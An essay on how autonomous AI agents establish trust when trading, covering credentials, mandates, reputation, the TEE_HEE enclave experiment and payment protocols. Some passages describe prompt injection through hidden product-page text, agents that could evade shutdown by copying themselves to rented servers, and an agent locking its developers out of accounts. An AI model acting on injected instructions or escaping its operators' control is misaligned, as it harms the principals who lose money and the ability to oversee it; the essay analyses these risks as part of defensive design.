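# Trust, verification and control in economies run by autonomous AI agents

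## What two software agents need to know before they trade

An AI agent is a software system, today usually a large language model connected to tools, that takes actions such as buying or signing without a person approving each one. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Since 2025, card networks, technology companies and blockchain developers have built ways for agents to pay, and agents now buy from shops and from one another, often from parties they have never dealt with. Bankers, cryptographers and software engineers disagree about how such parties can come to rely on each other and who should vouch for them.

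A small purchase illustrates most of the problem. A small firm runs an agent that is allowed to spend up to 50 euros a week. The agent finds a useful data set for 40 euros, sold by another firm's agent. The two agents have never dealt with each other, and nobody at either firm will review the deal before the money moves.

### What each side has to find out

Each agent is a relying party, which means it must decide whether to deal with the other. In *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, the payments writer David Birch (2026) argues that merchants must be able to tell which agent placed an order, for whom it is acting, and whether that principal actually told it to buy. The principal's identity matters because agents have no money, rights or liabilities of their own ("yet", Birch adds), so the account that pays always belongs to a person or a company. If that company is an empty shell, the agent's credentials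 may be valid and still not lead to anyone who can be held responsible.

A signed note stating an agent's spending limit may not be enough to show that the agent may make a particular purchase. The Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group that promotes identity systems without a central provider, gives the example of an agent that can prove it may spend up to 50 euros on groceries this week. On Monday morning, a 40-euro purchase would be within that limit. If the agent instead spends 15 euros elsewhere before Thursday, the same purchase would exceed the limit, but the note would not show this. Someone therefore has to keep a running total, and the seller has to be able to rely on them.

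The buyer's agent needs to know who the seller is too. Birch expects buying agents to check whether a shop is a real business and whether the bank account is the right one, and to go elsewhere faster than people do. The agent also needs to know whether the seller will deliver. This is hard to check when buying data, because the buyer can't judge a data set without seeing it, but already has a copy once it has seen all of it.

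*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) sets out four ways to check delivered work: the buyer inspects it, a trusted third party audits it, a cryptographic proof establishes some property of it, or several checkers with an incentive to be honest agree on a verdict. The firm's agent can count rows and test the file format by itself. Those checks don't show whether the figures are true, and an audit would probably cost more than 40 euros.

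The remaining question is who pays if the file turns out to be worthless. Some consumers share this concern. In Visa's *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index* (2026), 28% of consumers wanted a clear assignment of liability when agents buy, compared with 22% who wanted certified agents. Among merchants, 44% wanted strong protection against unauthorised transactions.

### Keys, credentials and ledgers

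Nearly all the technical answers start from a pair of linked numbers. An agent's software generates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which it can give to anyone. It can use the private key to create a signature for a message. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature was made with the matching private key, without learning the private key.

The seller's agent tests whether the buyer's agent can use a given private key by sending it a random number that has never been used before, called a fresh challenge. The buyer's agent signs the number and sends it back. If numbers were reused, an eavesdropper could record an old signature and replay it. A correct answer, called a proof of possession, shows that the signer can use the private key, but not whether anyone else can too.

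A key has no name attached. A decentralised identifier, or DID, is an identifier that its holder creates, without needing a company to grant it, and links to public keys that anyone can look up. With a DID, the seller's agent can recognise next month that it is dealing with the same party as today. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of a system of agent registers on the Ethereum blockchain, points out that DIDs establish identity but not a record of behaviour, just as the certificates behind secure websites authenticate a domain but not the conduct of whoever runs it.

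A verifiable credential is a signed statement by an issuer about a holder, which a relying party can check without contacting the issuer about each use. In the data-set purchase, the firm's bank could be the issuer and the buyer's agent the holder. The buyer's agent presents a statement that the holder of a certain key may spend up to 50 euros a week for the firm until the end of March. The seller's agent looks up the bank's public key and checks the signature. It then sends a fresh challenge to confirm that the presenter can use the key named in the statement, and checks that the credential has not expired and that the bank has not revoked it. The seller's agent cannot tell from these checks whether the bank was careful when it issued the credential.

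Payment companies call a signed record of spending authority a mandate. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) describes a commercial credential system for agents and includes a sample mandate. The sample allows orders at one shop's address, sets a maximum per transaction, and permits at most 20 actions an hour between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. Zurich time. It has no weekly total, so it would not by itself enforce the small firm's limit.

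Some systems also write identifiers, revocations or ratings to a public ledger, usually a blockchain. Many computers share this record, and no single one can alter it without the others noticing. The ledger preserves false entries as well as true ones. Because a new identifier costs almost nothing, one seller can create five hundred of them and have each "buy" a file and leave a glowing rating. This is a Sybil attack, in which one party uses false identities to appear as many. A seller with a bad record can also abandon it and return under a new identifier.

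### Reputation and trust

Tomašev and colleagues define reputation as the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability, and trust as a private threshold that one party sets for one kind of task. An agent can therefore have an excellent reputation and still not be trusted with a particular job. If the seller's agent has sold nine hundred weather files at two euros each without a complaint, that record is only weak evidence about a 40-euro file of company accounts. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that agents can inflate their records by accepting only simple, low-risk work.

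The same paper also describes trust as a degree of belief in the other side's ability to do the task, which differs slightly from a threshold. The two descriptions are consistent if the buyer buys when its belief is higher than its threshold.

Suppose a data set costs the firm 40 euros and is worth 60 euros to it, and the firm loses the whole price if delivery fails. If p is the chance of proper delivery, the purchase is profitable on average only if 60p > 40, so p must exceed two thirds. If somebody guarantees 30 euros back on failure, the condition becomes 60p + 30(1 − p) > 40, and p only has to exceed one third, even though the seller's record is the same. Compensation can therefore make up for a lower chance of delivery, and much of the disagreement over agent commerce is about whether to put effort into arranging compensation or assessing reliability.

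### Six grounds for relying on another agent

*Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) has the most useful list so far of the sources of trust between agents. It compares the protocols that companies and blockchain developers had proposed and identifies six sources: claim, brief, proof, stake, reputation and constraint. All six could play a part in the 40-euro purchase.

A claim is anything an agent states about itself. Under A2A, Google's protocol for messages between agents, each agent publishes an "AgentCard" that lists its identity and skills. The seller's card might advertise cleaned retail prices for the past seven years. The buyer needs such claims to find the seller, but nobody has checked them, and a language model can misstate its own abilities without any intent to deceive. A brief is a similar statement backed by a signed credential, such as a company register's confirmation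 that the seller exists or a bank's confirmation of what the buyer may spend. Whoever relies on a brief depends on the issuer, and on how quickly the issuer withdraws credentials that are no longer valid.

Proof replaces someone's word with evidence about an event or a computation. The seller's agent could sign a receipt for each file it sends. It could also use a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical demonstration that a statement about hidden data is true, to show before payment that the table has a million rows and no gaps. Special hardware can also report which code a machine is running. Hu and Rong point out that proofs guarantee integrity, not alignment. For example, a table with no gaps may consist of invented numbers. Such proofs also take computing time and engineering, which may cost more than a 40-euro sale brings in. The brief and proof categories overlap, since the taxonomy counts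 digital signatures as proof and every signed credential needs one.

With a stake, the seller puts down a deposit, say another 40 euros, and loses it if the file is bad. A person or program has to judge whether it is. Deposits also do little to deter a seller who behaves well through many small sales and then cheats on a large one, or who doesn't mind losing the money. The firm's agent can also check the seller's reputation, meaning the ratings left by earlier buyers, at almost no cost. But a new seller has no ratings, and a dishonest seller may have written its own.

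Constraint, by contrast, does not require the buyer to learn anything about the seller. The firm's bank refuses any payment that would take the week's total above 50 euros. If the seller's product page contains hidden text that the buyer's language model reads as an instruction to keep buying, a trick known as prompt injection, the firm loses at most 50 euros that week. Hu and Rong describe constraint as a substitute for trust, not a measure of it, and for small sums it may be most of what a buyer needs. It does not help the seller, who still wants to know whether the payment could be reversed.

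They conclude that no single mechanism is enough, and that systems should demand more evidence as the possible harm grows. They propose four tiers. The second lowest covers small, reversible payments and would require a signed statement of intent, narrow permissions and a durable receipt, with a small refundable deposit and a minimal reputation for agents that want their early limits lifted. The data set's price puts it in this tier, but it fits less clearly as a reversible trade, because nobody can take back a copied file even if a bank reverses the payment. The proposal is reasoned from a comparison of designs, not from measured losses.

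### How much agents buy and sell today

Agents account for very little of all card payments. *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reports that Visa processed 281 billion transactions in its last financial year and did not disclose how many came from agents. Its chief executive, Ryan McInerney, told investors in October 2026 that agent commerce "remains very small" next to the rest of the business and would stay so over the next four quarters. Mastercard's chief executive, Michael Miebach, spoke of "early days" on the company's call, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*. Mastercard's agent volumes are rising week on week, but the company said they were not yet significant.

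The closest figure to a market share is an estimate, cited by Mastercard in July, that agents mediate 0.4% of online purchases worldwide and 0.2% of their value. If that is right, the average agent purchase is about half the size of the average online purchase. Forecasts for 2030 range from 5 trillion dollars down to a tiny fraction of that, too wide a range to be much help.

Consumer agents have grown quickly since that estimate. On 8 September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, as Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported. By late October, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had started using it. Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of about $200, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*.

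Marketing Brew's *Meta’s Muse is popular, but personal agents still face barriers to adoption* reports that more than a quarter of users had shopped with Muse. These numbers can't simply be multiplied, because *メタが赤字覚悟で「Muse」を広める理由*, from the Japanese outlet ASCII, gives the quarter as a share of weekly active users and notes that the average includes travel bookings. The figures from Visa, Mastercard and Meta also don't separate purchases that an agent completed alone from those that its user confirmed at the last step.

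Amazon has blocked Muse, while PayPal, Shopify and Stripe allow it, according to PYMNTS's *Is Muse Really the Answer to Meta’s AI Woes?* The article also reports that OpenAI closed its Instant Checkout feature even though merchants had signed up for it. Consumers are also wary. In a survey that Visa (2026) published in September, only 23% of Americans trusted generative AI to handle payments for them. About 61% said they would trust Visa to handle such transactions, though Visa had an obvious interest in that result.

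Trade between software agents, as in the data-set purchase, is harder to measure. Kroehl cites one marketplace where 69,000 bots have made 165 million transactions totalling 50 million dollars. That comes to about 30 cents each, so a 40-euro data set would be a very large order there. The figures are second-hand, and Kroehl's company sells trust services for agents. The survey *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) finds that most work on blockchain systems meant to support such trade is still at the stage of local protocols, proposals and prototypes.

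### Four views on who should supply the trust

Banks, card networks and large platforms want to vouch for agents themselves, and Birch reports that Mastercard already holds that only registered agents may transact. The Decentralized Identity Foundation instead wants agents to carry credentials that any shop can check, because an agent that deals with many unconnected businesses cannot count on them all sharing one identity provider. A third group favors open registers of identities, ratings and independent checks, sometimes backed by deposits. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) is a draft standard of this kind for Ethereum, meant to let agents deal with each other without prior trust. The most radical proposal is to give an agent sole control of its keys and money, with no access even for its builders, so that anyone dealing with it relies on its code and hardware rather than on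 an owner's good faith.

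## Proving control and merely asserting it

Giving an agent sole control of its keys reassures a stranger only if the stranger can check that no one else has them. Builders can announce that they have given up all access to their agent, but they could make the same announcement if one of them had kept a copy of the key. What an outsider can check depends on exactly what the builders or the agent claim.

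### Five claims about control

An agent might make any of the five claims below. People often treat evidence for one of them as evidence for the next.

| Claim | What would prove it |
|---|---|
| "I am agent X" | Someone the relying party trusts has linked the name X to a public key, and the agent signs with the matching private key |
| "I can use X's key" | A signature on a fresh challenge |
| "Nobody else can use it" | Evidence that the key came into being inside hardware that never releases it |
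| "This code, and no person, decides when it signs" | A signed hardware report of which code is running, and an audit of that code |
| "My principal can still direct me" | A command that the running code obeys, and evidence that the principal can still give it |

Any program can claim to be agent X without having access to X's key, so the seller's agent in the data-set purchase should ask it to sign a fresh challenge with that key.

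A correct signature still leaves open how many parties could have made it. Suppose an engineer at the small firm copied the agent's private key to a laptop before leaving for another job. If the seller's agent now sends a challenge, the laptop can answer it as well as the firm's agent can. With some signature schemes the two answers would match bit for bit. With others they would differ, and both would pass. The seller's software computes

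verify(public key, challenge, signature) = valid or invalid,

and none of the three inputs carries any information about where the private key is or how many copies exist. Asking for more signatures doesn't help, because the engineer can supply those too.

Proving exclusive control of a key requires evidence about the key's history. If a person could ever read the key, no later precaution can show that they didn't keep a copy.

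A person may control a key even if nobody can copy it. Some companies keep a key only on a small device that signs when an employee presses a button, so the employee decides what it signs. To rule out this kind of control, an outsider has to know which program can request a signature and what prompts it to do so. Language models make it somewhat less clear who is in control, because the program may decide when to sign while text that somebody else wrote, such as a product page, largely determines what it signs.

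Even if no person decides when an agent signs, it doesn't follow that its principal can still direct it. The builders may have left out any command for stopping it or changing its instructions. If they included one, an outsider could find it in the code, but would also need to know that the principal still holds the key or password it requires. The small firm can direct its agent today without special hardware, because it can stop the program or ask the bank to block payments, so it may have no use for a proof of exclusive control.

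### Names, shared keys and capability cards

Most agents identify themselves with much weaker evidence than a signature. When software requests a web page, it sends a user-agent string, a line of text that is supposed to name the browser or program, but anyone can write any name in it.

The security company DataDome, which sells protection against unwanted bots, tested how many websites check more than the name an agent gives. DataDome's *The AI Agent Identity Crisis* describes sending requests to 698,214 reachable sites under the name ChatGPT-User, which belongs to the agent that fetches pages for ChatGPT users. Of these sites, 79.7% let the request through without challenging it, and 17.8% stopped it. OpenAI publishes the internet addresses from which the real agent connects, so the sites could have detected the false requests by comparing addresses.

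DataDome's test shows that nearly 80% of websites either didn't try to tell a genuine agent from an attacker or didn't act on what they found. DataDome concludes that they can't tell the difference, but the test doesn't show that. Many sites let anyone read their public pages, so they have little reason to check the name of a visitor who is only reading. It would be more useful to know how many sites gave a visitor using the false name something they refuse to anonymous visitors. DataDome says that security systems often allow well-known AI agents more requests and give them fewer tests, but it doesn't measure how many of the sites did so.

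Some bots falsely use the names of well-known AI agents. DataDome (2026) reports that nearly 8 billion requests from AI agents reached its network in the first two months of 2026. It counted 16.4 million requests that falsely used the name of Meta's crawler and 7.9 million that falsely used ChatGPT-User's. PerplexityBot had the highest share of false requests, at nearly 2.4%. Most requests under these names were therefore genuine, which probably explains why so many sites get by without checking. But a low overall share doesn't help a site that impostors target. In one case, what looked like hundreds of thousands of visitors from ChatGPT turned out to be bots that made 22 requests a second, and one of them opened 109 product pages in five seconds.

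Traffic from AI systems can also be disguised as traffic from ordinary browsers. DataDome found requests from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, that were labeled as coming from iPhone and Mac browsers.

The makers of honest agents share the blame, since by DataDome's count 80% of AI agents offer no proper means of identification. A company can identify its agent by publishing the agent's IP addresses, letting websites look up which domain an address belongs to, or using Web Bot Auth, a protocol with which an agent signs its requests. An address check shows only that a request came from the company's servers, which all of its users share. DataDome reports that attackers have already used ChatGPT's infrastructure to attack a website's database, and such a request would pass an address check.

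Inside companies, agents more often identify themselves with an API key, a long random string that a program sends with each request. An agent can sign a challenge without revealing its private key, but it has to reveal an API key to use it. Anyone who intercepts the API key or finds it in a log file can use it too. If five agents share one API key, the service that receives it can't tell which of them placed an order, and the company can't cut off one without cutting off all five.

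Biometric Update's *Who verifies the verifier?* cites a survey of more than 1,600 technical leaders by the software company Gravitee. In the survey, 46% still used shared API keys for their agents, and 88% had confirmed or suspected a security incident involving an agent in the past year. These figures don't show that shared keys caused the incidents.

Capability cards, such as A2A's AgentCards, are assertions too. A signature on a card would show that the holder of a certain key wrote it, but not that its contents are true.

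### TEE_HEE and Truth Terminal

In October 2024, a small group of developers tried to prove the much stronger claim that an AI agent alone controlled its accounts. They came from the AI company Nous Research and from Teleport and Flashbots, two groups that work on blockchain technology. They named the agent TEE_HEE, after the trusted execution environment (TEE), another name for a secure enclave.

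The builders had in mind Truth Terminal, a popular AI account on Twitter (by then renamed X). According to Nous Research, such accounts need a person to copy the model's replies into Twitter by hand, or at least to manage the passwords. Truth Terminal's operators may have relayed every word faithfully, but they could also have written posts themselves or deleted the model's without followers noticing. The builders call this the "mechanical turk problem", after the eighteenth-century chess machine with a human player hidden inside. They object that observers had no way to find out whether the operators had cheated, though they don't accuse anyone of doing so.

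People can't choose to forget a password they have seen, so a promise would not have helped, and the builders needed passwords that no person had ever seen. They ran the agent in a secure enclave, a hardware-isolated part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator should not be able to read or change. The enclave used Intel's TDX, which isolates an entire virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). The virtual machine had no administrator login, and the builders say an administrator could influence it only by stopping it.

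The Ethereum wallet was the easy part. The program created a private key inside the enclave and never sent it to any outside service. Twitter was harder, because an existing account already has a password that some person knows, and companies offer their customers several ways back into an account they have lost. The program had to close all of them:

1. The builders gave the program the address and password of an email account. Using a browser inside the enclave, the program checked that the email account had no recovery options and replaced its password with a newly generated one.
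2. It logged in to Twitter and replaced that password in the same way.
3. It made the email account the contact address for Twitter, deleted any linked phone number, disconnected other apps and logged out all existing sessions.
4. It obtained an access token from Twitter, which let it read, post and send direct messages without the browser.

From then on it posted every 30 minutes. The builders used the email provider Cock.li because it allows accounts without a recovery address. With an ordinary provider, they could have recovered the email account and then used it to reset the Twitter password.

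Followers had seen none of this, so they needed evidence that it had happened. An enclave's hardware can produce a remote attestation, a signed report of which code is running inside. The builders name four fields as the most important:

- The first is a hash of the virtual machine's image and its start-up parameters. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, which changes if any part of the file changes.
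- The program itself fills in the user report data. TEE_HEE put the name of its Twitter account there and requested the report immediately after it had reset the password.
- The hardware configuration indicates whether the machine's basic start-up software is a version known to be secure.
- The signature chain leads back to a public key of the chip's manufacturer, Intel.

The user report data connects the enclave to the outside world. A report that contains the account's name can exist only if the program had taken over the account. An agent that trades would put its public key there instead. The seller could then send a fresh challenge, and a correct signature would show that the answer came from the holder of the key in the report. This proof of possession can become part of a proof of exclusive control, provided that the code keeps the key inside the enclave.

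### How an outsider checks the report

Phala, whose software ran TEE_HEE's virtual machine, published a guide to checking the report. An outsider first verifies the hardware's signature. They then have to establish that the machine started from a known system image, that this image has no back door, and that the machine then loaded the right program and nothing else.

For the last of these steps, the hardware keeps a log that software can extend but not rewrite. The log begins as a string of zeros, M₀. Each time the machine records a component with hash hᵢ, the hardware computes

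Mᵢ = SHA-384(Mᵢ₋₁ followed by hᵢ),

where SHA-384 is a standard hash function. TEE_HEE's log had three entries, for the system's files, the application and a certificate. An outsider runs the three published hashes through the same formula and compares the result with the value in the signed report. If the two agree, the list is complete and in the right order, since adding, dropping or swapping an entry would give a different result.

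The application's entry was the hash of a configuration file, which names the program to run. Normally an outsider would hash the file and compare the result with the entry, but the builders couldn't publish this file because it also contained API keys and other secrets. Instead, they used a zero-knowledge proof to show that a file with the recorded hash contains the right program name in the right position, without revealing the rest.

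The proof has two gaps. It covers only the line with the program's name, so outsiders have to trust the other settings in the file. Phala also admits that the system image was "not fully reproducible" at the time. If it had been, anyone could have built the image from its source code and compared hashes. Instead, outsiders had to search the finished image for back doors, which takes much more skill and is easier to get wrong.

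Very few of the account's followers can have done any of this, and at first nobody could. According to Phala's timeline, TEE_HEE started at 3:16 p.m. Pacific time on 29 October, two of its creators announced it at 4:11 p.m., and they released the code at 7:19 p.m. For about three hours after the announcement, followers had only the builders' word, as with Truth Terminal.

At 4:45 p.m. somebody created a cryptocurrency called $TEE, and its nominal value reached 45 million dollars. Phala argues that the attestation makes it easy to verify that the agent had no link to the token. This is true in the narrow sense that an audit of the code could show that the agent neither issued nor controlled the token. A hardware report cannot show whether somebody close to the project bought any.

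### What stayed unproved

The language model that wrote the posts ran outside the enclave. The program sent its requests to OpenRouter, a service that passes them on to models run by various companies, and the builders acknowledge that they trusted OpenRouter to handle the requests faithfully. Someone at OpenRouter, or at the company running the model, could have written a post and returned it as the model's answer. The enclave would have published it, and the attestation would have looked the same. There are ways to prove which model produced an answer, but TEE_HEE did not use them.

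The agent ran on a single machine, so the builders could also shut it down and end the experiment whenever they liked, even though they couldn't make it post something else.

The builders had also limited the agent's exclusive control to seven days, after which the code printed the account's credentials to a log that the administrator could read. They wanted a way to recover the account or pass it to a new AI owner, which was a sensible precaution with an untested system. But the time limit shows why the date of an attestation matters. On the eighth day, the original report still had a valid signature from genuine hardware, even though people could once again log in to the account. Someone could have learned this by reading the code, but not by checking the signature alone.

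The program had shut out its own developers, but Twitter and the email provider still had power over the account, and the builders' list of trusted parties omits both. Twitter could suspend the account or change its password. The email provider could presumably read incoming mail, including a link for resetting the Twitter password. The builders suggest a partial remedy, in which platforms would run their login systems in enclaves that outsiders can check.

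For one week, TEE_HEE's evidence supported the claim that none of its developers could log in to the account or use the wallet's key, provided the hardware and the unpublished settings were sound. That is a narrower claim than the builders' "truly autonomous" agent, but much more than anyone could say of Truth Terminal. Whether it was worth the trouble depends on what the agent is for. The builders call any agent without such an attestation a sophisticated puppet, but a firm that sends an agent to buy data may be quite happy with a puppet that the firm itself controls.

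### Automation and autonomy

Companies that offer wallets for agents often claim, more loosely, that an agent with its own wallet is autonomous because it can earn, spend and survive by itself. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026), a survey from the multi-university cryptocurrency research initiative IC3, lists this among the field's misconceptions. The researchers are hardly hostile to the technology, and two of them list Flashbots as an affiliation.

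The survey by Allen and colleagues separates two meanings of autonomy. In AI research, a system has intelligence autonomy if it acts on what it perceives and has learned, and not only on fixed rules. Blockchain developers use the word for what the survey calls execution autonomy, which a program has if nobody can tamper with it, censor it or shut it down. Today's agents have a good deal of intelligence autonomy but mostly lack execution autonomy, because whoever runs the servers can switch them off.

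A wallet doesn't make the model more capable or stop an operator from shutting down the server. It does let the agent pay without waiting for a person to approve each payment, but the small firm's agent can already do this with an ordinary bank account and a weekly limit. The survey also notes that software can use conventional financial systems. Allen and colleagues allow a more defensible reading of the claim, which is that a blockchain may process an agent's payment on the same terms as a person's, where a bank might refuse it. But this is a property of the payment system, and people benefit from it as much as agents do.

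An agent with funds could rent a second server before somebody turns off the first. To survive this way, it would also need two things that the wallet doesn't provide: software that can copy itself and start again elsewhere, and a key that the operator can't use to empty the wallet in the meantime.

TEE_HEE had some execution autonomy by the survey's definitions, because for a week its operators could not tamper with it, though they could still shut it down. Allen and colleagues distinguish three protections that a trusted computer may offer: confidentiality, which keeps data secret; integrity, which prevents tampering; and availability, which keeps the system running. An enclave can provide confidentiality and integrity. Blockchains are much better at availability, since many computers hold the same record, but they don't keep data secret by themselves, so an agent with a secret key can't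 simply move onto one to avoid being shut down.

### Weak points in the hardware

TEE_HEE's builders argue that exclusive ownership of an account requires physical hardware, and that cryptography alone can't provide it. If they are right, every proof of exclusive ownership depends on trusting a chip and its manufacturer. Ethereum already relies heavily on this kind of trust. According to Allen and colleagues, software that uses trusted computing builds nearly half of its blocks.

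Researchers have published attacks on secure enclaves in which someone with physical access to the machine gets at data that the hardware should protect. Phala's claim that even attackers with physical access can't tamper with the agent is therefore too strong. For most uses of enclaves, these attacks are a modest worry, because cloud companies guard their buildings and have no wish to steal from their customers. They are a bigger problem for a proof of exclusive control, which has to show that the agent's own operators are excluded, because those operators may well have physical access to the machine.

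An attacker who broke into one enclave and extracted the secret its chip uses to sign attestations could then run any program on an ordinary computer and produce a valid report that it was running safely in an enclave. An outsider who checked every hash would find nothing wrong. Relying parties can use the hardware-configuration field to reject machines with outdated start-up software, but this helps only after someone has discovered and published the flaw.

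### Doubts about signatures

Each of these checks also assumes that nobody can work out a private key from the public key. That assumption came into doubt for some widely used schemes in December 2026. On 2 December, the NSA, the US signals-intelligence agency, and two other government offices announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The three offices saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. Neither statement names an algorithm.

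The best public clue is a list of methods that the NSA has told operators of national security systems to find and remove. Some of these methods are common in software signing and in cryptocurrencies. Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds* that the guidance doesn't describe any of them as broken, and that none had been approved for such systems to begin with.

The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, nevertheless reads the list as a warning about one family of methods, 256-bit elliptic curves. Two common signature schemes, ECDSA with the curve P-256 and Ed25519, use these curves. He thinks the curves are probably broken or much weaker than people had believed, and that the attack runs on ordinary computers. He considers the older RSA method acceptable as a stopgap. Others are more cautious. Constantin (2026), in *Prince*, reports that Matthew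 Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, told engineers to treat RSA as affected too.

The evidence about P-256 is mixed. Martin (2026) reports in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of 'break' circulate* that the security writer Bruce Schneier had heard from a reliable source that it was broken. Schneier added that he didn't know the details, and that cryptographers call any scheme "broken" if it turns out to be weaker than designed. The cryptographer Adam Back replied that the NSA's approved list has left out P-256 since 2015, so its absence is not new. From 15 March 2027, Google's Chrome browser will show a full-page warning for websites whose certificates depend on an authority that signs with P-256. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, is also moving away from the curve but says it has no inside information, according to CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch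 widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning*.

Back's point weakens the inference from the list, but OpenAI and Anthropic have since confirmed that some cryptography now in use has a weakness. No one has confirmed which signature schemes it affects, if any, or what an attack would cost.

If the weakness does extend to the schemes that agents use, an enclave offers no defence, because an attacker who can compute the private key from the public key doesn't need access to the machine. The attacker can sign as the agent even though the original key is still inside the enclave and the attestation is still accurate. If the attacker could also compute the chip manufacturer's private key, they could forge attestations as well.

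Some cryptocurrency companies are already taking precautions. The Block's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their AI models found weaknesses in internet cryptography* (2026) reports that the exchange Binance is moving reserves to new addresses whose public keys have never appeared on a blockchain, and the bitcoin company River is moving about 32,231 bitcoins for similar reasons. This works for savings because an address can receive money while its public key stays hidden. An agent with a decentralised identifier can't do the same, because the identifier exists to let strangers look up its public keys.

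Agents will have to switch to other signature schemes. The US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which should also withstand quantum computers, include a signature scheme called ML-DSA. OpenAI and Anthropic say their findings don't affect these standards, and both now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) still asks organisations to finish their most urgent changes by the start of 2031.

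As Valsorda notes, issuing new keys does not make authentication secure while others still accept vulnerable ones. Shops, registers and other agents would therefore all have to stop accepting the old keys. The small firm can give its agent a new key in an afternoon, but an agent whose key no person can reach could change it only if its builders had written that ability into the code before giving up their own access.

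## The case for letting banks, card networks and platforms vouch for agents

If the small firm's agent loses its key or buys the wrong thing, the firm can call its bank. The bank checked who owned the firm before opening the account, bears some of the losses from fraud, and can often reverse a payment. Banks, card networks and large platforms argue that they should extend these services to agents, since buyers and sellers already depend on them. In *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (2026), Pablo Fourez of Mastercard writes that people want reassurance that "someone has their back when AI acts on their behalf".

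On this view, the seller of the data set needs to know that a bank will pay, but doesn't need to know much about the buying agent. The bank needs to know that its customer authorised the payment.

Andrew Shikiar heads the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, which replace passwords with keys stored on a person's device. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), he argues that agents need a verifiable identity and limits set by a person who can withdraw their authority at any time. He wants the industry to act before fraud forces it to, and notes that US card fraud had passed $16 billion by 2014, when American cards still relied on magnetic stripes. The card industry put up with the losses for years before it switched to chips.

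### Delegation through existing logins

The easiest way to let an agent act for someone is to give it their password. The website then can't tell the agent from the person. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a paper from the OpenID Foundation, calls this impersonation and recommends explicit delegation instead.

The recommendation builds on OAuth 2.0, the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may see your calendar. If you agree, the app receives an access token instead of your password. The token is a string that the calendar service accepts for limited purposes. For agents, the paper proposes a token that identifies both the user who delegated authority and the agent using it. A shop could then record that the firm's agent placed an order, and could block the agent without locking out the employee whose account it uses.

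*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) describes how an agent would get such a token. The user logs in to an OpenID provider, a company whose logins other websites accept, then registers the agent there and issues it a delegation token. A website can check both the user's login and the agent's token with that provider, so a shop that already accepts the provider's logins doesn't have to trust a new party.

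These standards fit agents imperfectly. According to *AI Identity* (2026), OAuth relies on a person consenting at the time and on authority passing only once, from the user's app to one service. An agent that buys something while its user is asleep doesn't meet the first condition, and an agent that hires another agent doesn't meet the second. Companies that use OAuth unchanged end up letting agents replay the user's own token or giving them API keys with broad permissions, and either way they lose the record of who did what. According to the paper, the lack of a standard format for chains of delegation is also holding back adoption in large companies.

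A login token usually gives access to an account and lets whoever is using it decide the details of each purchase. A bank deciding whether to release 40 euros needs more specific authorization.

### Registers of approved agents

Visa and Mastercard have each set up a way to tell shops which agents they have approved. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, an approved agent signs the requests it sends to a shop's website, and the shop checks the signature against Visa's register of approved agents. In Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol Specifications*, the shop rebuilds the signed text from the request and verifies the signature with the agent's public key. According to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, the agent states whether it is browsing or buying and whether its user already has an account with the shop, and it can add payment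 details. In the sample request in Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce*, the signature expires after an hour and includes a single-use number.

The signature is much better evidence than a user-agent string. It shows that Visa has approved the agent, but it doesn't by itself show that the agent's principal ordered a particular data set.

Mastercard's Agent Pay also registers and authenticates agents before they can transact, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*. Birch reports that all of Mastercard's card issuers in Europe can now handle Agent Pay, and that Visa announced live agent purchases with more than 30 European issuers and merchants in July 2026. These reports are stronger evidence of readiness than of use. In a post quoted in Biometric Update's *Identity sector moves to close trust gap in agentic commerce*, Mastercard says its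 live European purchases took place in "controlled" scenarios.

### The data-set purchase under Google's protocol

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) deals with an agent's authority to make a particular purchase. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every language model as a potential attacker, including the buyer's own. Ordinary code has to do all the checking, and a person has to approve the agent's authority on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls.

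AP2 has two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the seller checks it. A payment mandate covers how the agent may pay, and the buyer's bank and the seller's payment processor check it. Either kind is "open" while it only sets limits and "closed" once it names a specific purchase.

Suppose the firm's bank provides both the trusted surface, as a page in its app, and the card. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current specification, would then handle the data-set purchase like this:

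1. On Monday, the agent proposes limits, and the bank's app shows them to an employee: 50 euros in total, until Sunday night. The employee approves with a fingerprint. The app signs an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate with the firm's key. Both contain the agent's public key, so only someone with the matching private key can use them.
2. On Thursday, the agent finds the data set. The seller signs an offer that states the file, the price of 40 euros and the terms.
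3. The agent writes a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate for this offer and signs both with its own private key. Each contains a hash of the offer and a hash of the open mandate it relies on.
4. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the bank. The bank checks the signatures and the limits, then returns a payment token, a stand-in for the card number that works only for this purchase.
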